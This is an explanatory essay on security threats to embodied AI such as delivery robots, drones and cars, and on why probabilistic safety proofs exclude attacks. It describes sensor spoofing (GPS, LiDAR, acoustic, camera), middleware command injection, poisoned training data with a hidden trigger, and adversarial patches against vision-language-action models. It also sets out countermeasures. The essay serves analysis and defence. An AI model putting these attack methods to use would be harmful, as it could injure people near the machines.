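# Security threats to embodied AI, and why they are kept apart from probabilistic safety proofs

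## Embodied AI, safety and security

An embodied AI system is a physical machine whose perception, planning or control depends on learned models, which are software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and many drones are examples. A factory arm that repeats one preprogrammed path is a robot but not embodied AI. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of the field by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction.

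According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), robots in the 1980s and 1990s ran on handcrafted rules. Over the next two decades, engineers used machine learning for single components, such as recognizing objects in camera images, and from the 2010s they began to train policies that turn sensor readings directly into movements. The newest systems add large language and multimodal models, so people can give them tasks in ordinary words.

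A robot's mistake can injure people nearby before they have a chance to review it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer stays on a screen until somebody acts on it. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) point to hundreds of crashes during road tests of autonomous vehicles, and their references include the case of a stacking robot that crushed an employee to death in South Korea in 2023. Deliberate attacks can cause the same injuries as these accidents, but largely separate groups of researchers deal with the two problems.

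### From the phone to the wheels

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 identical delivery robots. Each is a knee-high wheeled box with cameras, a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), a satellite-positioning receiver, a mobile-data modem and a locked lid. A customer orders lunch through the company's phone app.

The app sends the order over the internet to the company's cloud service, which checks the account, picks a robot, works out a route and sends the robot a job over the mobile network. One program on the robot receives the job and passes it on through middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. A common choice is ROS 2 running on a protocol called DDS. A program publishes messages on a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. The learned model computes a speed and a turning rate many times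 a second from the job and the latest camera images and LiDAR points.

Those numbers go back through the middleware to a driver program, which sends them over the robot's internal wiring to the motor controller. The controller is a small computer with its own firmware (the software stored in a device that starts and runs its hardware). It converts the numbers into current for the wheels. The robot moves, its sensors record the street from a slightly different position, and the model computes again.

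Feng and colleagues sort the parts of an embodied AI system into four layers. They consider this division useful but say others are possible.

| Layer | On the delivery robot | Link to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Cameras, LiDAR, positioning receiver, battery, motors and their controller | Device drivers and internal wiring, such as the CAN bus common in cars |
| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, message-passing software | Middleware topics |
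| 3. Algorithm and decision | The learned model, with its perception, planning and motion control | Mobile network, remote programming interfaces, update and telemetry channels |
| 4. Cloud and data | Customer accounts, maps, fleet management, training data, software updates | None; the phone app connects here over the internet |

Each of the 10,000 robots has its own copy of the first three layers, but they all share one cloud layer. A worn wheel bearing therefore affects one robot, while a bad model update can affect the whole fleet by the next morning.

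Each layer also generally acts on whatever its neighbour sends it. The motor controller will carry out a well-formed speed command from any program unless the designers built in a check. Feng and colleagues describe an attack that depends on this, in which an unauthenticated program joins the robot's message network and publishes a false speed setting that takes the motor out of its safe range. The attack does not involve the learned model, so it would work even if the model were flawless.

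### One collision, two causes

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by faults, errors or chance events. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make a system do what it should not. The two differ in the cause of harm, but the injuries can be identical.

A robot crossing a side street might hit a cyclist because its LiDAR returned no points where the cyclist was. A stray reflection from a passing sheet of glass could have spoiled the measurement, or someone could have aimed a laser at the sensor and timed the pulses to hide the cyclist. The second case is sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it reports as real. In either case, the model receives the same false picture and computes the same speed. Feng and colleagues point out that an adversarial laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure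 in LiDAR. A spoofing attack that ends in a crash is both a security incident and a safety incident.

So an investigator cannot read the cause off the damage. The difference shows in what happens next. Nothing steers the next sheet of glass towards a busy crossing, whereas the person at the window can choose the hour, wait for a cyclist and try again after a miss. (This is also what makes attacks awkward for anyone who wants to prove something about failure rates.)

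Software flaws make safety and security slightly harder to separate. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dangers from outside the machine, such as attacks and bad weather, from those that arise inside it, such as worn parts and bugs. It adds a category for cases that combine the two, such as an attacker using a software bug to take control of a robot or vehicle. The bug is unintentional, and a safety engineer would have had reason to fix it. But an attacker may be able to trigger at will a bug that random events would trigger only once in a century.

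The literature does not use "safety" and "security" consistently, so the word "safety" in a title does not reliably show whether a paper covers accidental failures or deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues note that one Chinese word, *anquan*, means both, and they define safety broadly enough to include adversarial attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and sorts them first by the capability involved, from perception through planning to action, and then by type of attack and defence.

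### What an attacker can reach, and wants

A hardware attack tampers with or disturbs the machine's physical parts, such as its chips, memory, ports or wiring, and the attacker usually has to touch the machine. A malware attack uses software that acts against the owner. The attacker gets it onto the robot, or onto a computer the robot depends on, over a network, through a port or inside an update. A web attack goes through the websites, apps, cloud services and programming interfaces that manage the machine, and requires only a network connection.

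Sensor spoofing fits none of these descriptions well. The attacker has to be near enough to get light, sound or radio signals to the sensors, but does not have to touch the machine. Xing and colleagues mention a civilian drone that an attacker hijacked with false satellite-positioning signals.

Physical access to a robot is easier in some settings than in others. A factory robot works behind a fence among people who know each other, while a delivery robot travels alone on public pavements, where a passer-by can pry open a panel or steal the whole machine. A network attacker does not need physical access and may be in another country. Xing and colleagues give default passwords and unencrypted links as typical vulnerabilities.

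The remaining route is the supply chain, where an attacker tampers with a component, software library, training dataset or supplier update before the robot is deployed. Feng and colleagues sketch a case in which an attacker adds a poisoned recording of robot movements to the training data. The trained model behaves normally until the robot encounters a particular scene. The robot then makes an unsafe movement, long after the tampering and far from where it took place.

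The number of robots an attacker can reach matters as much as the difficulty of the attack. Physical tampering affects one robot at a time, while control of the cloud service can reach all 10,000. But someone who buys or steals a single robot can study it at leisure, and if the company stored the same secret in every machine, extracting it from that robot may give access to the rest.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and knows, as well as what they can access. Xing and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three grades that recur throughout this literature. A white-box attacker has the system's full design and the model's parameters, as anyone does when the robot's software is open source. A gray-box attacker has partial access, typically through high-level interfaces. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and watch the result. Keeping the design secret does little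 against a black-box attacker, since anyone can put an object in front of a camera.

The most obvious motive for an attack is to hurt somebody, and Li and colleagues list collisions and physical injury among the dangers that attacks can cause. They also list privacy breaches and leaked logs. A delivery robot carries cameras past front doors all day, which makes it useful to a spy or a burglar. An extortionist would lock the operator out of its robots and demand a ransom, and a company with a fleet stranded on the pavements of several cities has a strong reason to pay quickly. Other attackers may want the robot only as a way into the company's network, where they can look for payment records or staff accounts. Sometimes the attacker has no interest in the owner. Xing and colleagues mention the Mirai botnet, whose operators took over internet-connected devices with weak passwords and used them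 together to flood other people's services with traffic.

Of these aims, only injury requires the robot to move wrongly. This matters for the research on proofs because He and colleagues define "safe" as the absence of system failures, such as collisions, falls and excessive contact forces. A robot that films a house for a burglar while staying on the pavement has not failed in that sense.

### The sentence that leaves attacks out

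He and colleagues argue for what they call provable probabilistic safety, which means proving that a system's residual risk, the expected rate of harmful failure over the situations it meets in use, is below a set threshold. At the end of their introduction, they set aside the security of such systems, "including hardware attacks, malware attacks, web attacks, etc.", and refer the reader to two surveys. The one sentence that excludes security gives no reason for doing so.

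The exclusion of security threats is narrower than it first appears. He and colleagues allow for "adversarial" variables in the environment, within limits set by law and domain knowledge, and give the example of people who actively try to break the safety measures. The proof therefore covers, at least in principle, a teenager who jumps in front of the delivery robot to see whether it will stop, but not one who replaces its software. It is unclear whether the proof covers the person with the laser, because spoofing a sensor alters neither the hardware nor the software, but the list of exclusions ends in "etc."

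The two surveys are odd sources to cite on attacks on robots. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) covers 281 papers on language models: 83 on their uses in defence, 54 on their uses in attack and 144 on weaknesses in the models themselves. It discusses hardware attacks and malware as things a language model might help somebody do, such as analysing the signals that leak from a chip or writing ransomware. Yao and colleagues note that language models cannot directly access physical devices. Their material on web services is more relevant. They report a test of 51 apps built on language models in which 17 had vulnerabilities, 16 of them of a type that lets an attacker run code on the app's server. That finding matters to a robot company with such an app in its cloud layer, but it doesn't cover the company's motor controllers.

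The other reference, *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), covers attacks on learning algorithms, from naive Bayes classifiers to deep neural networks, during training and use. Its abstract mentions automatic driving once, in a list of applications that also includes facial recognition and malware detection.

Neither work is a survey of robot security, and better sources were available. Feng and colleagues list two surveys of robot cybersecurity, from 2022 and 2023, and a 2017 survey of attacks on computer-controlled physical systems. Citing weaker sources is a small fault in an article about another subject, but the citations are not evidence that someone else has the problem under control.

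### Who studies the attacks

Most research on security threats to embodied AI comes from four communities. Robot-security researchers look for weaknesses in commercial robots, their controllers and their middleware. Researchers in cyber-physical systems study plants and vehicles in which computers control a physical process. One of their specialities is using the physics of that process to detect false readings, such as a report that a robot is still moving when its wheels have stopped. Hardware-security researchers study chips and memory, including side channels, which are unintended leaks (through power consumption, for instance) from which an attacker can infer a secret key. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study inputs and training data that make learned models fail, such as a slightly altered stop sign that a vehicle's vision model misreads.

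These groups overlap less than the layers of the machine do. Feng and colleagues find that surveys of robot cybersecurity cover the two lower layers but treat the decision layer superficially, that surveys of language-model agents cover almost nothing but the decision layer, and that surveys of cyber-physical systems predate large models. They conclude that no earlier survey deals rigorously with all four layers. This may be a little strong, since they credit a 2025 Chinese-language survey with systematic coverage of all four in their own comparison table, and survey writers have an interest in finding a gap.

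Ma and colleagues argue that researchers treat embodied AI either as a "vulnerable brain" or as a "fragile body", and that both approaches miss failures that arise between the two. For example, a robot arm might receive an instruction like "clear the area" and apply far too much force. The instruction is harmless and the motors follow the software's commands, so a specialist in language-model security who inspected the instruction and a specialist in control systems who inspected the motors could both find nothing wrong.

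## What a probabilistic safety proof assumes

Ideally, engineers would prove that a delivery robot is safe in every scenario, meaning every sequence of events it could meet in operation. He and colleagues call this provable deterministic safety. It has worked to some extent for systems in simple surroundings. On a city street, however, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and He and colleagues know of no autonomous vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free. They settle instead for the probabilistic claim, which is about an average. It therefore depends on which scenarios are included and how often each one occurs, and an attacker can change both.

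### The average

He and colleagues write x for a scenario. For the delivery robot, x could be one complete mission, including the weather, the path of every pedestrian and every movement of the robot. The function f(x) is 1 if the mission contains a failure and 0 if it does not. The system, including its learned model, is φ. The environment, meaning the way everything outside the robot behaves, is π. Together, φ and π determine how likely each scenario is, and P(x; φ, π) stands for that probability distribution. (The system has to appear in it because a robot's habits affect what it meets. One that keeps close to the wall meets fewer cyclists.)

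The residual risk is the expected value of f, and the claim to prove is

E[f(x)] < θ, where x follows P(x; φ, π)

and θ is the threshold. He and colleagues allow f to give worse failures higher scores, but for simplicity they mostly use 0 and 1, which makes the residual risk a plain failure rate.

For cars, they suggest a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of the respondents in a study of public attitudes found acceptable. For aircraft, they suggest 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and they say that embodied AI systems often need failure rates below 10⁻⁶. A rate per flight hour is of little use for judging a robot that makes ten short trips a day, and a company would have to decide how many trips or miles each person's share represents before it could test against a rate "per population". The calculations below use θ = 10⁻⁶ per mission, or one failure in a million deliveries.

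He and colleagues combine statistics with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program and a model of its surroundings. They set aside a region of scenarios, Ω, in which formal methods can show that no failure occurs. For the delivery robot, Ω might contain every mission at walking pace on a dry, empty pavement. The claim is then that f(x) = 0 for every scenario in Ω and that the scenarios outside Ω contribute a risk below θ.

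Formal methods can't establish safety on their own because they are conservative. To be sure of covering every dangerous state, they also treat many harmless states as dangerous, and a robot that avoided all of them might be unable to operate. But even a partial proof greatly reduces the testing needed. If Ω covers 99% of missions, a failure rate of one in 10,000 among the other 1% is low enough for an overall rate of one in a million. Engineers can demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 with a hundredth of the tests needed to demonstrate one in a million.

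The proof about Ω, which shows that the robot always stops in time on an empty pavement, assumes that the brake command reaches the motors and that the robot runs the program the engineers analysed. He and colleagues acknowledge that systems may still fail in scenarios that engineers have verified as safe, because the model in the proof differs from the real machine.

### Three million clean missions

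Suppose the true failure rate were one in a million missions. The probability that n independent missions would all pass without failure is then 0.999999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999, or just under 3 million. At any higher failure rate, the probability of 3 million missions without a failure would be below 5%. A company that runs 3 million independent missions without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

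Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the same minimum for robots in simulation, and a bound that still works when some runs fail. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million missions. The required number of missions doesn't depend on the robot's complexity, so it is the same for a simple wheeled robot as for the robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom that they also simulate. To check their bounds, they ran simulated walking and swimming robots in batches of 100 runs, allowed each bound to be wrong 20% of the time, and repeated the test 1,000 times. The bounds held at least 80% of the time.

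*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser version of the argument. It says that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still drive a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

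A hundred robots making ten trips a day would need more than eight years to complete three million missions. Testing to the aircraft threshold would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Companies therefore have to rely on simulation and on statistical methods that get more information out of each run.

Importance sampling is a shortcut that He and colleagues recommend. The simulator produces dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on real streets, and the engineers correct for this afterwards. If children run out from behind vans a thousand times more often in the simulator than in reality, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. The correction only works if the engineers know how often the event really happens. They can use traffic data for children running out from behind vans, but nobody has comparable data on how often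 people take over delivery robots.

Another method, extreme value theory, estimates the frequency of crashes from near misses. One measure of a near miss is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Short intervals are common enough to record, and a curve fitted to them gives the probability that the interval falls below zero, which means a crash. He et al. warn that the assumptions behind this method may fail in most practical cases. These assumptions would be especially doubtful in an attack, because an intruder could make a robot that had kept generous gaps for years collide without any near misses first.

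Testing several versions of the software and releasing one that passes also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the company tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate right at the threshold. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Vincent and colleagues show that a valid guarantee must correct for this selection. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which doubles the requirement to about 6 million clean missions per version.

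### From the simulator to the street

All of these calculations assume that the simulator represents exactly the conditions the robot will meet, and that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues state both assumptions and add that neither ever holds exactly in practice.

He and colleagues deal with this by adding up errors. They start from the true risk, which depends on the real system φ and the real environment π. The engineers have only a model of the environment, π̂, so the proof replaces π with π̂ and adds the amount by which the risk could change. It then replaces φ with φ̂, the system as it behaved in testing, and adds another such amount. Finally it replaces the expected value with the average over n test missions, which adds a sampling error. The result is a sufficient condition for safety outside Ω:

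(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ

More tests shrink the sampling error, and 3 million missions make it small enough for θ = 10⁻⁶, but they don't narrow either of the two gaps. For example, if a simulator uses the wrong friction for wet leaves, running more missions in it won't correct that error.

Since f lies between 0 and 1, neither gap can be larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions it compares, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. He and colleagues mention a bound of this kind as the simple option and ask for research into tighter ones. The simple bound can be loose. If the share of missions with puddles is 0.001 higher on the street than in the simulator, the distance is at least 0.001, and the bound on the risk cannot be lower than that, even if the robot handles puddles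 perfectly.

Natural differences between the simulator and the street allow a better argument. Suppose no scenario is more than twice as common on the street as in the simulator. The failure rate on the street is then at most twice the simulated rate, so the company needs to show at most half a failure per million simulated missions, which takes 6 million missions without a failure. That is a lot of testing, but not an unreasonable amount. However, the argument requires every dangerous scenario to have some chance of occurring in the simulator. If a scenario has a positive probability on the street but zero probability in the simulator, no multiple of the simulated failure rate can account for the failures it causes.

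Vincent and colleagues provide bounds that tolerate a difference between simulation and reality, but the user must specify how large that difference is. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a method for bounding a simulation gap at every state of a machine and for every command. The bound holds with a stated probability, and engineers can tighten part of it by running more simulations. The framework of He and colleagues needs this kind of tool. For now, though, Li and colleagues report that guarantees from virtual tests often fail to hold outside the laboratory, and testing dangerous failures on real streets instead would expose people to them.

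### Where an attack enters

Someone who aims a laser at the robot's LiDAR does not alter its software, so the attack changes π. The engineers built π̂ from recordings of ordinary streets, which presumably contain no lasers aimed at robots, so the environment gap includes every collision the attacker causes. For changes in the environment, He and colleagues propose that the company collect new data and adjust π̂. They expect this to be necessary only occasionally, because most of the environment stays much the same for long periods. That is reasonable for weather and traffic, but an attacker can adopt a new method overnight, and the new data would consist of the attacks that the proof had failed to allow for.

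An intruder who alters the robot's software changes φ, so the robot no longer runs the program the company tested. He and colleagues discuss this problem for legitimate updates. They say that a single update can change a system so much that engineers have to verify it again each time, and that they know of no effective solution in practice. A company knows when it has issued an update, but nobody tells the test engineers about an intruder's change, so they have no reason to repeat the tests. The proof for Ω also fails, because it concerned the original program.

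Third, an attacker can tamper with the records. The supplementary proof by He and colleagues assumes that the test results f(xᵢ) are correct, and none of its error terms covers a false entry. When failures are this rare, small changes matter a great deal. Five failures in 3 million missions support a bound of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. If an attacker deletes those five entries, the log appears to support a bound of 10⁻⁶. Nobody checking the average would notice, since fewer than two in a million entries have changed. Someone who can tamper with the street recordings can also distort π̂, which makes the simulator leave out the wrong things.

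The bound is useless for a single robot that an intruder controls. The scenarios that follow may have almost nothing in common with the tested ones, so the total variation distance can approach 1, and the bound then guarantees only that the failure rate is below 100%. The bound is more informative over the whole life of a fleet. If an attack affects one mission in a million, it can raise the average risk by at most one in a million. Whether the proof still holds therefore depends on the share of missions that attackers affect and on how many of those end in harm.

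### Ten thousand robots

The company's 10,000 robots each make 10 missions a day, or 100,000 in total. With θ = 10⁻⁶, the proof allows at most 0.1 expected harms a day, or about one every ten days. Suppose that once every ten years an attacker gains control of some part of every robot (a fleet-wide compromise), and that 1% of one day's missions cause harm before staff can stop the machines. These attack figures are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

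The attack causes 1,000 harms in a day. Ordinary accidents, at the highest rate the proof allows, would cause about 365 in the whole decade. The table spreads the attack's harms over all the missions in between, on the assumption that accidents alone use up the full threshold.

| Fleet-wide compromise (invented) | Added risk per mission | Total risk per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
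| Once in 100 years | 0.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 27 years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 10 years | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

If such attacks come once a century, leaving them out matters little, and a company with an accident rate of 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ could count them and still be under the threshold. If they come once a decade, they cause most of the harm, and the true risk is nearly four times what the company claims to have proved.

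The company cannot learn from any safety test which row it is in. The 3 million clean missions contained no attackers and would have had the same results in every row. Waiting for evidence isn't practical either. Attacks don't arrive at a steady rate, but even if they did, the company would need about 82 years without a compromise to show with 95% confidence that compromises happen less than once every 27 years.

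The company could ask security experts to estimate how often attacks will happen, but adding that guess to the proof would bring back the problem that He and colleagues set out to avoid. They criticize an older method, quantitative risk assessment, because it relies on expert judgement and different experts reach different answers. They present their own framework as more objective because it measures things like crash rates. This seems a decent reason for leaving attacks out of the proof, though it is not a reason for ignoring them when deciding whether to deploy.

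The average also doesn't show how harms are spread over time. If robots fail independently and cause an average of 0.1 harms a day, two or more harms fall on the same day about once in seven months, and ten practically never do. But the online essay *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that machines sharing model weights (the numbers that training sets in a learned model) fail in the same way at the same moment. This can also happen by accident, after a bad update. The expected number of harms is the same whether failures come singly or all at once, so a steady trickle of accidents and a rare day with 1,000 of them can meet the same threshold on the average, even though hospitals would find the 1,000 much harder to handle.

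Giving worse failures a higher f wouldn't solve this, because each x describes one mission by one robot and contains nothing about the other 9,999. Skalse and colleagues describe a better tool, the societal risk curve, which sets a permitted yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. The regulator could then tolerate one injury every ten days and still refuse any appreciable chance of 1,000 injuries in one day. The company would still have to estimate the frequency of attacks, but the purpose of the estimate would be clear.

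### Hostile pedestrians and intruders

One could reply that the framework already includes hostile people, because He and colleagues use bounded adversarial variables alongside naturalistic ones such as weather and ordinary traffic.

Estimating how often people behave badly is difficult, but a proof can avoid the problem by assuming that they always do. In this worst-case form, the engineers define a set A of things that an adversary could do and require

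E[f(x)] < θ for every behaviour a in A

where x now depends on the system, the naturalistic part of the environment and a. If the risk stays below θ against the worst behaviour in A, it also stays below θ however often people choose that behaviour. The frequency that was missing from the fleet calculation drops out.

This works fairly well for a hostile pedestrian. People can run only so fast and cannot appear from nowhere, and a simulator can make someone jump out from behind the worst-placed van at the worst moment in every mission. Failure must be defined carefully, because a person determined to bump into a robot will always succeed. If harmless bumps count as failures, the worst-case risk is 1 and no robot passes, but a slow robot with good brakes might pass if only injuries count.

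Limiting the set A to lawful behaviour excludes most attackers by definition, because hijacking a fleet is a crime, as is tampering with somebody else's robot in most places. The limit does make sense for a driver who is aggressive but obeys the traffic rules.

An intruder who rewrites the software is harder to account for, because the inequality lets a vary but keeps φ fixed. One could extend it to cover every program an intruder might install, but these include a program that drives at the nearest person whenever the cameras detect one. The worst-case risk is then close to 1, unless something the intruder cannot change limits the robot's speed or force. Narrowing this set of programs requires evidence about who can install software on the robot, which comes from examining locks, keys and accounts. Neither traffic engineers' knowledge of streets nor test missions provide that evidence.

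The limits can also be too tight for attacks that do stay outside the machine. In adversarial training, which He and colleagues describe, engineers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs that lie within a fixed distance of a real one. The model may then resist every disturbance of that size, but an attacker with a printer or a laser need not stay within that distance.

Even with a sensible set A, somebody has to find the worst behaviour in it. If A contains 50 strategies, the company can run 3 million clean missions against each, or 150 million in total. It needs no correction for multiple tests, because the robot has to pass all of them. But a pedestrian's timing and direction vary continuously, so any list is incomplete, and a search that finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed one. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to testing in general, arguing that an adversary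 may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They favour proofs based on explicit models of the world, so they have an interest in showing that tests are weak, but the objection is sound, and it also applies to proofs based on sampling.

In their supplementary proof, He and colleagues describe the environment gap as the error in modelling the naturalistic variables, and they never mention the adversarial ones. Their formulas use the general symbol π, however, and the algebra is valid for any fixed environment, including one with a hostile pedestrian. The proof would therefore extend fairly easily to a single known strategy, if the test missions included it. To cover a whole set of strategies, it would need a further step, missing from the supplement, showing that the errors stay small for the worst of them.

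## False sensor signals and planted inputs

An attacker can make a delivery robot misbehave without opening its case or changing its software. The robot still works as its engineers intended, but it acts on false information about the street.

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor record a false measurement. A planted input is a real object, sign or sentence that the sensors record correctly but the learned model mishandles. Spoofing usually takes equipment and some skill with electronics, while a planted input can be made cheaply with a sheet of paper.

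### Satellite positioning

A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and it needs four such distances to find its three coordinates and correct the error in its clock. An error of one microsecond in a travel time makes that distance wrong by 300 metres.

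Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km up, so their signals are extremely weak at ground level and a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A jammer only drowns out the signals, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals with slightly wrong timing, and the receiver reports a false position as if it were correct. The attacker has to be within radio range but doesn't need to know anything about the robot's model.

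In the best-known demonstration, in 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its flight controller made it descend until a safety pilot intervened.

A false satellite position does more harm when the machine has little else to navigate by, as may be the case for a drone over open water. A pavement robot mostly locates itself by matching LiDAR points to a map, because satellite positions are often several metres off between tall buildings.

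One countermeasure is a digital signature on the satellite's data, which Europe's Galileo system has offered since 2025. It lets a receiver reject invented data, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. The other main countermeasure is to compare the reported position with an estimate from the robot's wheels and motion sensors. This easily catches a crude attack, such as one that makes a robot at walking pace appear to jump 50 metres in a second. A slow attack is harder to catch because the wheel-based estimate also drifts. If it drifts by 1% of the distance travelled (an invented but plausible figure), then after 500 metres the robot cannot distinguish a false shift of 5 metres from ordinary error, which is enough to put it in the road.

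### Laser pulses and mirrors

A LiDAR calculates distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. A reflection from an object 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor registers an object at 15 metres.

To do this, the attacker needs a laser of the right wavelength, a clear line of sight to the sensor and good timing. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, assumes an attacker at the roadside who knows the sensor's publicly available scan pattern and has no access to the model.

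Researchers have been spoofing LiDAR since about 2015. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the first attacks added a few hundred false points to a scan. The strongest can now alter about 7,000 points, or 99% of those within an 83-degree angle, and a related attack erases nearly all the points across 80 degrees.

The erasing attack fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement picks up several false returns and the scan turns into random noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier work in which no existing mitigation reliably prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. Filtering the finished scan doesn't help because the false points look statistically the same as real ones. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of returning light, from which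 a LiDAR normally extracts its points.

These attacks also work on moving vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2025), Sato and colleagues used a laser that automatically tracked its target to make an object disappear from the LiDAR data of a real car driving at 60 km/h. They succeeded in at least 96% of attempts. This is much better evidence of a practical threat than a simulation would be, though the attackers were specialists with purpose-built equipment.

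LiDAR spoofing can also give a machine a false estimate of its own position. Many robots use simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which lines up each scan with earlier ones to work out how far the robot has moved. Fixed false points often fail to disrupt SLAM in cities and indoors, where the real scene has plenty of features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) moved the false points over time in a pattern designed to disrupt the matching, which raised the attack's success rate in such places. Their defence compares the SLAM estimate with dead reckoning, which estimates position from the robot's motion sensors alone. They report that it detects the attack and reduces the resulting drift.

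Some attacks on LiDAR need no laser. A mirror deflects the sensor's pulse, but the sensor calculates positions as if light had traveled in a straight line, so it can miss the mirror and record the reflected object in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker could use this to add objects to a scan or remove them. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) recounts that other researchers have placed objects of particular shapes on a vehicle so that a detector no longer recognizes it.

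The usual countermeasure is to check the LiDAR against a camera or radar, and against its own scans from a moment before. An obstacle that appears only in the LiDAR data may be false, but it may also be real and hard for the camera to see, so ignoring it is risky. The mirror attack exploits this ambiguity.

An attack on the sensor doesn't always cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack through the later steps. Removing an object leads to a collision only if the vehicle lets LiDAR outweigh its other sensors when it combines their data, and the attacker can keep up the attack on a moving target at close range. The 96% reported by Sato and colleagues is the rate at which objects vanished, so the crash rate could be much lower for a vehicle with good cameras and radar.

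### Sound and interference

The motion sensors in drones and robots are tiny mechanical devices on a chip. The gyroscope contains a vibrating mass that moves sideways when the chip rotates, and the chip converts this movement into a rate of turn. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency also shakes it, so the chip registers a false rotation.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son and colleagues played sound from an ordinary loudspeaker at 15 types of gyroscope and found resonant frequencies for seven of them. They then attacked two drones that carried vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed soon after the sound began in all 20 trials, while the other did not. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues tested 20 types of accelerometer (a chip that measures changes in speed) and could bias the output of 75% of them.

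The attacker has to know the chip's resonant frequency and make enough noise near the machine. Designers can surround the chip with foam, filter its signal, or fit two chips with different resonant frequencies and compare their readings. Sound is less dangerous to a six-wheeled delivery robot than to a drone, because the robot does not need a gyroscope to stay upright. But Nagata and colleagues' LiDAR defence relies on motion sensors, so an attacker with both a laser and a loudspeaker might be able to defeat it.

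A bright lamp or laser can blind a camera. Subtler attacks exploit the rolling shutter, which most cheap cameras use to record an image one row at a time. A light that flickers quickly enough brightens some rows and leaves others dark. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler and colleagues used a cheap laser this way to hide up to 75% of the objects that leading detectors would otherwise have found.

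An attacker can use electromagnetic interference without a clear line to the lens. The camera's circuits act as small aerials, so a suitable radio signal adds voltages that the camera records as brightness. In 2022, Köhler and colleagues used this to change the brightness of individual pixels and disrupt a barcode scanner. They attacked CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and professional cameras but fairly rare on robots, so the result is weak evidence about the delivery robot's cameras. Metal shielding is the standard protection against interference. To protect against attacks that use light, designers can fit several cameras or choose one that exposes all its rows at once.

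### Patches that disrupt a robot arm

The remaining attacks leave the sensor's measurements accurate. The oldest well-known example on the road dates from 2018, when a vision model misread stop signs that researchers had put stickers on. An attacker designs such stickers by optimization. A program starts with an image and changes it step by step, keeping the changes that push the model's output furthest in the wrong direction.

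Researchers have recently used adversarial patches to attack vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. A white-box attacker can calculate an effective patch from the model's parameters. Most attackers don't have those parameters, so the threat is greater if a patch made on one model also works on another.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give a mathematical reason why it might. A model first converts an image into features, which are long lists of numbers. They compared the features that two models compute from the same images and found that a linear map A from one to the other explains about 65% of the variation. Suppose a patch shifts the features of the attacker's own model by Δz. The shift Δg in the victim's model then satisfies

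‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any shift, and ε limits how much the part that A doesn't explain can change. A big enough disturbance in the attacker's model must therefore carry over to the victim's, unless σ is close to zero. With 35% of the variation unexplained, ε may be large, so the inequality is more a reason to try the attack than a guarantee that it works.

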